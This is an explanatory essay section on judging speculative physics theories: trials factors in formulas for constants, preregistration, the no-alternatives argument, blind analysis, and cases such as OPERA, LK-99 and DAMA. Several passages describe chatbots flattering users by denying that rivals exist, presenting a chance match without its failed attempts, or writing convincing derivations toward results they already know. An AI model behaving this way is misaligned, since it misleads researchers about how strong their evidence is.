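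A ratio also compares only the two hypotheses someone chose. In an example Mayo discusses, one white swan favors "90 percent of swans are white" over "all swans are black" by an infinite ratio, but it does almost nothing to rule out that 30 or 60 percent are white. Similarly, a third theory that predicted 2.2 would fit the measurement of 2.1 as well as the idea that predicted 2.0.

Her other complaint is that the ratio is the same whether someone chose the hypothesis before or after seeing the data. The Bayesians she criticizes accept this and hold that the sampling plan doesn't change what the collected data show. In practice the two sides can often give similar advice. A Bayesian who learns that the author picked 2.0 after seeing the measurement can treat it as an adjustable value and use the ratio of 75. But the history of a prediction matters because the Bayesian can make this correction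 only if the author admits picking the value afterward.

### Formulas for the constants of nature

A coincidence with a 0.1 percent chance of happening by luck looks convincing. Someone who looks for it in 200 independent places will find at least one with a probability of

$$1-0.999^{200}\approx 18\%$$

The trials factor corrects for having looked in many places or tried many formulas. It matters most when people look for formulas that give the constants of nature in terms of numbers like $\pi$.

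Suppose a program generates 100,000 expressions whose values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. A match to within one part in 10,000, above or below, covers 0.0002 of that scale. The number of matches to expect by chance is

$$100{,}000\times\frac{0.0002}{6.9}\approx 2.9$$

So about three formulas will match any target in this range to within one part in 10,000. To reduce the expected number of chance matches to 0.05, the author would have to require agreement to within about two parts in a million.

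Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016) did a count like this with real expressions in *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*. They combined three numbers from a list of 14 (the digits 1 to 9, $\pi$, $e$ and three other constants) with two operations from a list of seven, such as addition and taking powers. This gives $14^3\times7^2$, or about 134,000 expressions. The chance that at least one expression matched every digit of a random number was about 86 percent for three-digit numbers and 1.2 percent for five-digit numbers. Adding more named constants to the list raised the five-digit chance to 42 percent.

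Amir and colleagues started from a 1951 paper by Friedrich Lenz that was only a few lines long. The proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, and Lenz noted that the best measurement of this ratio, 1836.12 ± 0.05, coincided with $6\pi^5$, which is 1836.118. Amir and colleagues conclude that this should surprise us "at least mildly," since the chance of such a match was 1.2 percent. That figure applies to a single target, and someone who tries 25 different five-digit constants has a 26 percent chance of matching at least one.

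Lenz's formula had no free parameter, so better measurements could test it. By 2015, the measured ratio was 1836.15267245, with an uncertainty of 0.00000075. The formula misses by about 46,000 times that uncertainty. It is still right to five digits, but a correction term chosen to make it fit the measurement would be a new free parameter.

Formulas for the fine-structure constant often match less than they appear to. The constant's inverse is 137.035999, and $\sqrt{137^2+\pi^2}$ is 137.036016, which agrees to about one part in eight million. But the formula already contains 137, so $\pi$ only has to account for the remaining 0.036, which it does to one part in 2,000. A search through the 100,000 expressions described above would turn up about a dozen matches that good. Dattoli (2010), in *The fine structure constant and numerical alchemy*, made this point with a formula built from $\pi$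 and 137 that fit the measured value to its last digit, and stated that it had no physical motivation.

Some striking matches have an explanation. The formula for the total heat radiated by a perfectly black body contains the number 40.8026..., which equals $2\pi^5/15$, and Max Planck's theory of radiation explains why. Others have no accepted explanation. In the early 1980s, Yoshio Koide found a simple relation between the masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau. It predicted a tau mass of about 1,777 MeV (a unit of mass in particle physics), but the measured value at the time was about 1,784. New measurements in 1992 moved the value to about 1,777. This is much better evidence for the relation than if Koide had fitted it to the new value afterward.

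A model can speed up such searches by writing a program that tries millions of formulas within minutes. A person with a calculator might try a few dozen in an evening and remember most of the failures, but the model's user usually sees only the winner. The model's training data also includes formulas that other people found in their own searches, and nobody knows how many failures those people had. Someone who asks for "a deep connection" between two constants can therefore get a match that needs correcting for a huge trials factor, with no sign that it needs correcting.

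The wording of the prompt and the materials supplied with it also affect the answer here. When Collins and colleagues asked ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 about the golden ratio and the fine-structure constant, it called the closeness a coincidence, which the version they had supplied with fringe papers did not do.

The author should ask for the search program and count everything it varied: the list of numbers, the operations, the target constants and the accepted error. A simple null test is to rerun the program on random targets of the same size. If most random numbers get an equally neat formula, the match is not evidence for the idea.

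### Putting the prediction on record

Preregistration means making a dated public record of a prediction and analysis plan before seeing the data. Free services such as the Open Science Framework store these records with a time stamp. The record lets other people see that the author did not choose the prediction to fit the result. A usable entry states:

1. The formula and the value of every parameter in it.
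2. The data the author will use, and what the author and the model already know about them.
3. The analysis, preferably as a finished program, including the rules for leaving out data.
4. The results that would count for the idea, against it, or neither way.
5. The auxiliary assumptions and how to check each one.
6. How many other formulas or predictions the author tried first.

For the Chronoweave, the entry might set $\tau$ at 10 billion years and $R$ at 1.2, and specify a measurement with an uncertainty of 0.05. A result of 1.15 or more would count for the theory, 1.05 or less would count against it, and anything in between would be inconclusive. The Chronoweave has an 84 percent chance of passing if it is right and about a 0.1 percent chance if the accepted theory is right. A result exactly at either cutoff would favor one theory over the other by a likelihood ratio of about 55.

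A vague registered prediction is of little use. If the entry reads "The Chronoweave predicts that dark energy changes over time," the author could claim success after almost any result that showed a change. A time stamp doesn't prove that the author had never seen the data, which may have been public for years. And someone could register twenty predictions and mention only the one that came true.

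Critics doubt that preregistration works as well as its supporters think. Rubin (2025) argues that researchers often depart from their plans for good reasons, such as a flaw they could find only after seeing the data. If the procedure permits such changes, nobody can say how many would occur over many repetitions, or therefore how often it would produce a false success. He concludes that preregistration then doesn't make it easier to judge how severe a test was, in either Popper's sense or Mayo's. This is a fair objection to treating a registered study as automatically reliable, but it has less force for a plan that consists of one number, one data set and a finished program, because there is little left to change. If something does have to change, the author can report the results of both the original plan and the new one.

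### When no test is within reach

For much of quantum gravity, no one can hope to complete such an entry. A collider built with today's technology would need a radius of hundreds of light-years to show the quantum effects of gravity directly, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), which retells and extends Kagan-Kans's article.

The author should first look for an effect that builds up over a long distance or time. Some theories of quantum gravity imply that high-energy light travels at a very slightly different speed from low-energy light. In 2009, the Fermi space telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays that had traveled for about seven billion years. The most energetic ray arrived within a second of the start of the burst, which ruled out the simplest versions of this effect at the energy where physicists had expected it. The test required a theory specific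 enough to predict the size of the delay, but it didn't require a giant collider.

If a theory makes no prediction that could fail, specialists can still look for mistakes in its reasoning. In November 2026, Oppenheim criticized a quantum gravity paper, Chandrasekaran's *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026). According to Huxiu, Chandrasekaran worked out several of its calculations and proofs over months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra. The paper derives the standard formula for a black hole's entropy and, at low energies, a version of Einstein's equations. These are useful checks, but they don't favor this theory over others that give the same results.

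One of the paper's main claims is that a bounded region of spacetime has only finitely many independent quantum states. The paper assigns each state a "clock" reading, based on the path of light to the region's edge, and keeps only the states whose reading stays below a limit. The argument works only if some states remain, but not infinitely many.

Six days later, Mogni argued in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (2026) that neither part is established. He shows that in a simplified version of the theory, the lowest possible reading grows without limit as the light's path is described in finer detail, so no state would remain. The original estimate had stopped at a fixed level of detail. He leaves open whether the full theory avoids this problem. The second part compares a region with the same region cut in two and rejoined. Mogni argues that one quantity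 in this comparison is finite only if the number of states is finite, which the original argument was supposed to prove.

This kind of criticism can sink a derivation without any experiment, but a successful reply would show only that the theory is consistent.

### The no-alternatives argument

Some physicists trust string theory partly because decades of searching have produced no rival that they find satisfactory. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that a failed search of this kind can support a theory. Call the theory $H$. It is "empirically adequate" if it agrees with all past and future observations. An alternative is a different theory that meets the same theoretical requirements and fits the same data, but predicts something different for future experiments. The argument has five premises:

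1. Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning that scientists have failed to find one tells us nothing more about whether $H$ is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the search, which includes the limits of the scientists' ability and resources, is independent of how many alternatives exist.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
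4. A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that $H$ is adequate.
5. There are at least two possible numbers of alternatives for which the smaller one makes both a failed search and the adequacy of $H$ strictly more likely.

If $T$ means that $H$ is adequate and $F$ means that the search failed, it follows that

$$P(T\mid F)>P(T)$$

The argument allows $H$ to have alternatives. It even allows some chance that there are infinitely many, as long as one isn't certain that there are.

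The increase can be small, however. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that $H$ has no alternatives and an 80 percent chance that it has many. $H$ has an 80 percent chance of being adequate if it has no alternatives, and a 10 percent chance if it has many. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Even if many alternatives exist, the search fails 10 percent of the time when the problem is easy and 90 percent of the time when it is hard. A failed search then raises the chance that $H$ is adequate from 24 to 33 percent, and the chance that the problem is hard from 50 to 77 percent. The failure is mostly evidence that the problem is hard, a weakness that Dawid and colleagues acknowledge.

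Ellis and Silk object that we cannot know there are no alternatives, since we may not have found them. The theorem still holds, because it allows for unknown alternatives, but their objection is a good reason to expect only a small increase. They add that the requirements may be mistaken. If gravity is fundamentally unlike the other forces, perhaps no single theory has to cover them all. Rovelli extends this point, arguing that any theory lacks alternatives if one chooses the assumptions to suit it. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival of string theory, also call their theory the only game in town, because they start from different assumptions.

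The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, which is a further reason for caution. Magnus (2009) considers this a deep problem in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*. Tushar Menon argued that a failed search for alternative theories matters only if one sets the starting probabilities in an implausible way. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the required values are reasonable in a successful field of research.

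The reply depends on the field's record, and so does Dawid's later defense. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid concedes that the argument isn't significant alone and combines it with two others. One is that similar theories in the same field also seemed to have no alternatives and later passed their tests. The other is that the theory turned out to explain things it was not designed to explain. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass. Physicists trusted it for decades before they discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. General relativity is a more awkward precedent. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) notes that Einstein was checking his theory against Mercury's orbit while he developed it, and that alternatives were in circulation.

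Much of the disagreement is over what "confirmation" means. Dawid uses the word in the Bayesian sense, in which any increase in a theory's probability confirms it, however slight, while most physicists use it for evidence strong enough to settle the matter. Rovelli warns that this difference lets people present weak confirmation as if it were strong. He and Dawid largely agree on the facts. Dawid writes that no field of science has ever had a case of conclusive non-empirical confirmation, and that he doesn't expect physics to produce one.

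### When a model cannot name an alternative

An author might ask a chatbot for a rival to the new theory, be told that none exists, and treat this as the failed search in the argument. Premise 5 requires that the search be more likely to fail when there are no alternatives than when there are some. A chatbot that tends to please the user may answer "none" either way. If it answers "none" 95 percent of the time when alternatives exist, and always when they don't, its answer raises the chance that the theory is adequate from 24 percent to less than 25 percent in the example above. If it never really searches, premise 5 fails and its answer is no evidence that the theory is adequate.

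A capable and neutral model would do better, but it learned mainly from what people have published, so it is best at finding alternatives that somebody has already thought of. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the absence of rivals* that the chance that scientists have overlooked rival theories depends on social and historical conditions, such as the structure of the scientific community. One conversation with a model is not a serious search for rivals in the way that decades of work by competing groups are, when each group has a reason to find something better. If the author developed the theory last month, nobody else has looked for rivals to it.

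In quantum gravity, the premise that a new theory has no rivals is usually false. String theory, loop quantum gravity and causal set theory all exist, and a model that fails to mention them when asked about a new theory has searched poorly. The author can test the model first by describing a solved problem in unfamiliar words and checking whether it finds the known rival explanations. An alternative named by the model is more useful than a failure to name one, because the author can compare the two theories' predictions.

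### What an author may claim

An author whose theory can't be tested yet can still report what they have found: "The equations are consistent in the cases we checked, and they reduce to general relativity at low energies. A search up to this date found no earlier version. The theory predicts this effect, which is too small for current instruments to detect, and a measurement of zero at this precision would refute it." A specialist can check each part. The author may also say they find the theory elegant or promising, as long as they present this as a reason to keep working on it.

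A new theory isn't confirmed, or supported by evidence, just because it reproduces results that the accepted theory also gives. Saying that "no experiment has contradicted it" is also misleading if no experiment could have.

Some theories don't predict anything that could be measured, even with ideal instruments. Ellis and Silk would ask a theory's author what observation would persuade them to abandon it, and would not call the theory scientific if there is none. Others think this standard is too strict. *Physics is not in danger of abandoning empiricism*, a physicist's blog post, is also skeptical of string theory but calls Ellis and Silk's appeal to falsifiability weak when they use it against theories of many universes. Whichever side is right, an author can present such a theory as mathematics or as a philosophical proposal. Ellis and Silk similarly suggest that journals could classify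 speculative work about the universe as mathematical cosmology.

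## Testing the prediction on independent data

After recording a prediction that could fail, the author compares it with independent data, which are data that played no part in forming the idea, choosing the analysis or training the model. A data set can be independent in one of these ways but not the others, so the author has to check all three.

Someone who notices a pattern in a data set and then tests for it in the same data will find it again, whether or not it means anything, because the test only repeats the observation that suggested the idea.

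Choices in the analysis can create a pattern too. Physicists discard much of their data using "cuts," which are rules about which events to keep. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, give an example with 2,500 background events and ten cuts that each keep 90 percent of them, leaving about 872. Suppose the analysts adjust each cut while watching the result, and each one keeps just 1 percent more events than it should in the place where they hope to see a signal. The false excess, measured in standard errors, is

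$$\left(1.01^{10}-1\right)\sqrt{2500\times0.9^{10}}\approx 3.1$$

Biased cuts can produce an excess this large, which looks like serious evidence, without anyone cheating. Klein and Roodman add that it takes some effort or bad luck to bias ten cuts this much. An automated agent that tries thousands of combinations could do it much more easily.

### When a model predicts a known result

Suppose a model derives from the Chronoweave that the proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, a number it learned in training. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, warns that a system that already has the result of a derivation can write convincing steps toward it without deriving anything. If the model can reach 1,836 from a false theory as easily as from a true one, the match with the measured value has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

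Using a measurement published after the model's training ended only partly solves the problem. A model that can search the web may find the number during the conversation. Abram also points out that a paper's contents spread through lecture slides, talk transcripts and Reddit posts, so removing the paper itself is not enough. The author usually knows the published value too, and can unintentionally steer the model toward it.

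An author can check a model's derivation of a known value, such as the proton-to-electron mass ratio of about 1,836, by giving a fresh session the same theory and a false target. If the model derives 1,911 just as easily, its derivation of 1,836 provides no evidence for the theory. Known results can still support a theory that has no adjustable parameters, as Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's general relativity, but it is hard to show that a model derived a known result without relying on it. Measurements that nobody has released or made yet avoid this problem because no model can have learned them.

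### Where to find independent data

An author has four main options, and certain faults can survive each of them:

| Source of data | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the same data set, set aside at the start | An analysis tuned to chance patterns in the rest | Instrument faults; the model may have trained on all the data |
| Public data from another instrument | Faults peculiar to the first instrument | Errors in a calibration or assumption that both instruments use; the model may know these data too |
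| A new measurement with the same instrument | Chance patterns in the old data; knowledge from training | Any fault still in the instrument |
| A repeat by another group with its own equipment | Most faults of the first group and its instrument | Errors in a method or recipe that both groups use; a wish to agree |

Setting data aside requires no new measurements, but it works only if the author does it before looking at the data. Klein and Roodman recommend splitting the data at random. If readings close together in time resemble each other, the author should set aside whole blocks of time instead of single readings. If the part used to develop the analysis is a large share of the data, say more than 30 percent, the author should leave it out of the final result. LIGO developed one of its searches on 10 percent of its data and discarded that part anyway. The reserved data can be used only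 once, because an author who looks at them, changes the analysis and looks again has started tuning the analysis to them.

Even separate groups can make the same mistake. Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 agreed with each other but were about 17 km per second too low. One later review suggested that experimenters had looked for errors only until their results came close to the accepted value. Klein and Roodman also examined about 80 measurements of four particle properties and found that they tended to lie closer to the average accepted at the time than to the modern value. They caution that the experiments may have shared technical faults, which would produce the same pattern.

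### How to keep the answer hidden

In a blind analysis, the analysts make all their choices while the result is hidden from them. In an early example from 1932, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The answer depended on an angle of about 340 degrees in his apparatus. He had his machinist build the apparatus with a slightly different angle, and did not measure that angle accurately until he was ready to publish.

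Modern experiments often use a hidden offset, which is a secret number added to the result. The KTeV experiment, which measured a subtle difference between matter and antimatter, had its program display

$$\text{displayed value}=\pm\,\text{true value}+C$$

A random number generator picked the sign and $C$, and the analysts knew neither. They could see how far a correction moved the answer, but not whether it moved toward the value they expected. KTeV had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating its errors, but kept $C$ secret until a week before announcing the result.

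*Flexible Yet Fair*, which recommends the method to psychologists, notes that it takes at least two people, one to hide the answer and one to design the analysis. An author working with a friend could proceed like this:

1. The author writes the analysis program and tries it on simulated data, including a null test and an injected effect.
2. The friend obtains the real data, alters them by a secret amount and keeps the key.
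3. The author runs the program on the altered data, removes faulty readings and estimates the uncertainty.
4. Both agree in writing that the analysis is finished, which results will count as a pass or a failure, and that they will publish whatever they find.
5. The friend hands over the key, and the author runs the program once more without changing it.

If a model helps with the analysis, the key must stay out of every folder and conversation the model can read.

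A graph can reveal a result even when the number is hidden. The BaBar experiment compared how particles and antiparticles decay, and the difference was visible from two curves, so its analysts also disguised the curves. Experiments that count events need another method. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory mixed an unknown number of look-alike events into its data and removed an unknown share of all events, between 20 and 40 percent. The calculation described in *Muon g-2* (2024) has two layers of secret offsets. Removing the first lets the team compare its separate analyses, while the second still hides the final result.

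Physicists disagree about whether a team may change its analysis after seeing the result. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) holds that an analysis is fully blind only if the team agrees to accept the result without changing any step. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result that everyone knows is wrong, and would allow corrections as long as the paper describes them. BaBar allowed changes when new data came in but, according to *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, no longer called the updated result blind. An author can satisfy both sides by reporting the original result first, followed by any corrected one. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, who called for wider use of blind analysis in a 2015 essay with the physicist Saul Perlmutter, told Stanford News (2015) that researchers should label later analyses "post-blind" and treat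 them as less credible.

Critics worry that blinding makes people miss surprises. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who spent his time reducing the background in a search for a rare decay because an earlier experiment had set a very low limit on it. The decay turned out to be about 100 times as common as that limit allowed, and he could have seen it on the first day. Looking openly at a small part of the data would have prevented the delay. Blinding also removes only the bias that comes from knowing the answer, so it doesn't correct errors caused by a broken instrument.

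### Four claims and what settled them

OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, timed neutrinos that CERN had sent through 730 km of rock. In September 2011, after a blind analysis, its team reported that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Critics suspected that the long proton pulses used to make the neutrinos had distorted the timing, so the team repeated the measurement with very short pulses. *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012) reports that 20 neutrinos again arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. This answered the critics, but both measurements relied on the same clock.

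Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) explain what was wrong in the corrected version of their paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*. A badly connected optical cable had delayed the clock signal by 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos seem early. A second fault, an oscillator running slightly fast, had partly offset the error. Data from LVD, another detector in the same laboratory, showed how long the problem had lasted. Some cosmic-ray particles pass through OPERA and then through LVD, 160 meters away. The time between the two signals had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds around August 2008 and shifted back when technicians reconnected the cable.

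A third detector, ICARUS, timed seven neutrinos, and their speed matched that of light within the measurement's uncertainty. OPERA repeated its measurement in May 2012 with better timing. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reports that the neutrinos' arrival time differed from that of light by 0.6 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 3 nanoseconds.

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, reported extra pairs of photons that could have come from a new particle with a mass of about 750 GeV, six times that of the Higgs boson. The excess in ATLAS was 3.6 standard errors, but only about 2 after correcting for the trials factor. The same correction reduced the excess in CMS from 2.6 to 1.2. The bump appeared in nearly the same place in data from two separate detectors, so an equipment fault was unlikely,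 but chance could still explain it. Roodman points out in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that searches for new particles are hard to blind because nobody knows in advance which masses to hide. After December 2015, however, physicists knew exactly where to look. By August 2016, each experiment had about four times as much new data, and the bump did not appear in it.

LK-99 is a material made from lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. In July 2023, a South Korean team claimed that it conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure, which no known material does. They reported a sharp drop in resistance near 104°C and showed a piece partly floating above a magnet. Laboratories around the world followed the recipe within weeks. Some also saw the drop or the partial floating, but none found superconductivity.

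Repeating the LK-99 recipe could not explain the sharp drop in resistance or the partial floating, because it also reproduced an impurity, copper sulfide. Copper sulfide changes structure near 104°C, which makes its resistance fall sharply. Ordinary magnetism can account for the partial floating. Researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart then grew LK-99 crystals without copper sulfide and found that the pure material is an insulator.

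The longest-running of the four disputes concerns dark matter, the invisible substance that makes up most of the universe's matter. As the Earth circles the Sun, its speed through the galaxy's dark matter changes, so a detector should register slightly more collisions around June 2 than in December. The DAMA experiments at Gran Sasso have reported this kind of yearly variation in sodium iodide crystals since 1997. According to *Hunting dark matter* (2026), the variation has reached 13.9 standard errors in one energy range and 15.3 in another. This rules out chance, so the dispute is about the cause.

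Far more sensitive detectors made of xenon and other materials have found nothing, but comparing them with DAMA requires assumptions about how dark matter interacts with each material. Two experiments therefore used sodium iodide too: COSINE-100 in South Korea and ANAIS-112 in Spain. Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa (2026), in *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors*, review the results. The table gives the size of the yearly rhythm, in counts per day per ton of crystal per keV (a unit of energy):

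| | 1 to 6 keV | 2 to 6 keV |
|---|---|---|
| DAMA, before its latest data | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 combined, about six years each | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |
| Disagreement, in standard errors | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The two teams added artificial signals to simulated data and confirmed that their analyses could recover them. ANAIS also used a blind procedure, according to *Snowmass2021 Cosmic Frontier White Paper* (2022).

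ANAIS still disagreed with DAMA by 4.2 standard errors after measuring how much light its own crystals give off when a particle strikes a nucleus and adjusting the energy range to match. The adjustment addresses an objection DAMA's supporters can raise, that crystals may differ in this light output, so the same collision could appear at different energies in different detectors. Heikinheimo, Sassi and colleagues (2026), in *DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal*, tried a wide range of possible dark matter interactions, along with changes to the crystals' response and the speeds of the dark matter particles, and found none that fit both DAMA and the other experiments.

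Nobody has explained what DAMA is seeing. One possible cause is its analysis, which subtracts the average rate from each year's data. If the background slowly decays, readings at the start of each year lie above the average and readings at the end lie below it, which resembles a yearly rhythm. *An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method* (COSINE-100 Collaboration, 2022) reports that a similar method applied to COSINE-100's data produced a rhythm about as large as DAMA's, but with its peak at nearly the opposite time of year. For this effect to explain DAMA's result, DAMA's background would have to grow steadily, and physicists know of no good reason why it should. Outsiders can't check because DAMA has not released its data, although COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 have shared theirs.

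Another project, SABRE, plans to run sodium iodide detectors in Italy and Australia. Dark matter should produce a peak on the same date in both places, but an effect of the seasons should not.

Theorists quickly proposed explanations for the three effects that turned out not to exist. They wrote about 500 papers on the 750 GeV bump alone. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012), a paper about faster-than-light neutrinos, ends with a note, added late in its preparation, that the cable was most probably to blame. Abram, who cites explanations of both OPERA's result and LK-99, argues that theorists can account for things that don't exist by choosing different assumptions. Abram proposes inventing phenomena to test whether AI systems can explain them.

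### A worked example

Suppose the Chronoweave's author asks a chatbot to look for evidence for the theory in public data. The chatbot searches 5,000 hours (about seven months) of readings from an underground detector that counts roughly 100 particles an hour. It reports that the rate rises and falls by 0.8 percent every 29.5 days, peaking at full moon, and attributes this to the Moon disturbing the ties between moments.

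The author first works out how strong this evidence is. A count of 100 typically varies by 10, or 10 percent, by chance. When someone fits a wave to $N$ readings that each scatter by $\sigma$, the standard error of its height is

$$s=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}=10\%\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{5000}}=0.2\%$$

The wave is therefore four standard errors high. At any one period, the probability that chance produces a wave at least this high is $e^{-4^2/2}$, or about 1 in 3,000. But the chatbot's program tried 2,500 periods. With that trials factor, pure noise would produce a "discovery" like this about 57 percent of the time. The result is still worth testing, because the author now has a definite period and peak time to look for.

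The laboratory has recorded another 20,000 hours, a little over two years, but has not released them. Neither the author nor the model can have seen these readings. With four times as many readings, the standard error falls to 0.1 percent. Before the release, the author registers a period of 29.53 days, the average time from one full moon to the next, and a peak at full moon. The program will calculate

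$$A=\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(t_i-t_0)}{29.53\text{ days}}\right)$$

where $y_i$ is the percentage by which the reading at time $t_i$ differs from the average, and $t_0$ is the time of a full moon. $A$ is then the height of the wave.

The highest of 2,500 noisy waves probably looks higher than it really is, so the author plans the test to detect a wave half as high as the one reported, 0.4 percent. A result of 0.3 percent or more will count as a pass, 0.2 percent or less as a failure, and anything in between as inconclusive. The chance of each outcome depends on the true height of the wave:

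| True height | Pass | Inconclusive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 percent, as reported | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.4 percent | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.2 percent | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| No wave | 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

A real wave of 0.4 percent would not pass the test in 16 percent of cases, usually because the result would be inconclusive. The test would probably miss a wave of 0.2 percent. The author would need four times as many readings to detect that wave as reliably as one of 0.4 percent.

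When the laboratory releases the data, a friend downloads them and adds an artificial wave with the same period and peak time. The friend keeps the wave's height secret, and it may be negative, which turns the peak into a dip. Because the wave is added to the readings themselves, graphs of the data don't reveal the answer either. The author removes hours when the detector was faulty, checks the uncertainty and declares the analysis finished.

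Suppose the program gives −0.17 percent for the altered data. If the friend's wave was −0.62 percent, the true result is 0.45 percent and the prediction passes. If it was −0.42, the result is 0.25 and the test is inconclusive. If it was −0.22, the result is 0.05 and the prediction fails. The author can't tell which case is true until the friend reveals the number, so the author can't adjust the analysis to get a pass.

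### What each outcome allows the author to claim

A result of 0.45 percent is about 22,000 times as probable with a wave of 0.4 percent as with no wave. The author can say that the detector's rate followed the phases of the Moon in data that nobody outside the laboratory had seen when the prediction was registered. This is a real finding, but not yet one about the Chronoweave, because the chatbot came up with the Moon's effect on the ties after seeing the rhythm and could have explained a 17-day rhythm just as well.

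The rhythm may also have an ordinary cause. If technicians service the detector once a month, for example, the rate might follow their schedule, and a few months of data would hardly be enough to tell that schedule from the Moon's cycle. A second detector at a different site, serviced on a different schedule, would test this. To support the theory itself, the author would have to derive a new prediction from it, such as the height of the wave in a different kind of detector, and test that.

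If the result is 0.05 percent, the author can report that the test found no wave of the expected kind, and that a wave of 0.4 percent would be 3.5 standard errors from the measurement. The data favor no wave over a wave of that height by about 400 to 1, but they don't exclude a wave of 0.1 percent. The author should also publish the failure so that the next person to find the original claim knows that someone has tested it.

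A result of 0.25 percent is about 7 times as likely if there is a wave of 0.4 percent as if there is none. If the author gave the wave a 1 percent chance beforehand, it now has about a 7 percent chance. The author may say only that the test did not settle the question, and can then register the same prediction for the next batch of data.

Physicists are in a similar position with a possible signal of dark matter. SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) reports that LUX-ZEPLIN, a xenon detector in South Dakota, recorded a single collision that is hard to explain by known causes. The team called it interesting but said it was not claiming to have seen dark matter, and it is still collecting data. *The Search for a Top Dark Matter Candidate Was Losing Hope* (Michelman, 2026) reports that scientists at Gran Sasso were working to confirm the result in November 2026.

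### When an author may question a failed test

An author may fairly question a failure by pointing to a fault that others can check without relying on the result. The detector may have been unstable for months, according to its log. The program may not recover an artificial wave of 0.4 percent added to the data, or the analysts may have departed from the registered plan. The test may also have been too weak. The ANAIS researchers, for example, knew in advance that three years of data would give them a sensitivity of only about 2.5 standard errors to DAMA's signal, so they kept measuring.

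The objection about DAMA's crystals was fair in that it led to a measurement that could have supported it. The objection became much weaker when ANAIS made that measurement and the disagreement remained.

If the author responds to a failed test by moving the peak to the new moon, changing the period slightly or keeping only the winter readings, each change creates a new hypothesis, which needs new data. An agent could try hundreds of such variations in an afternoon, and one of them might well pass by luck.

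Authors who object to a failed test can ask whether they would have raised the same objections if the prediction had passed. OPERA's cable would have been just as loose if the result had been dull instead of exciting. The author and the friend should therefore look for the same faults whatever the result.
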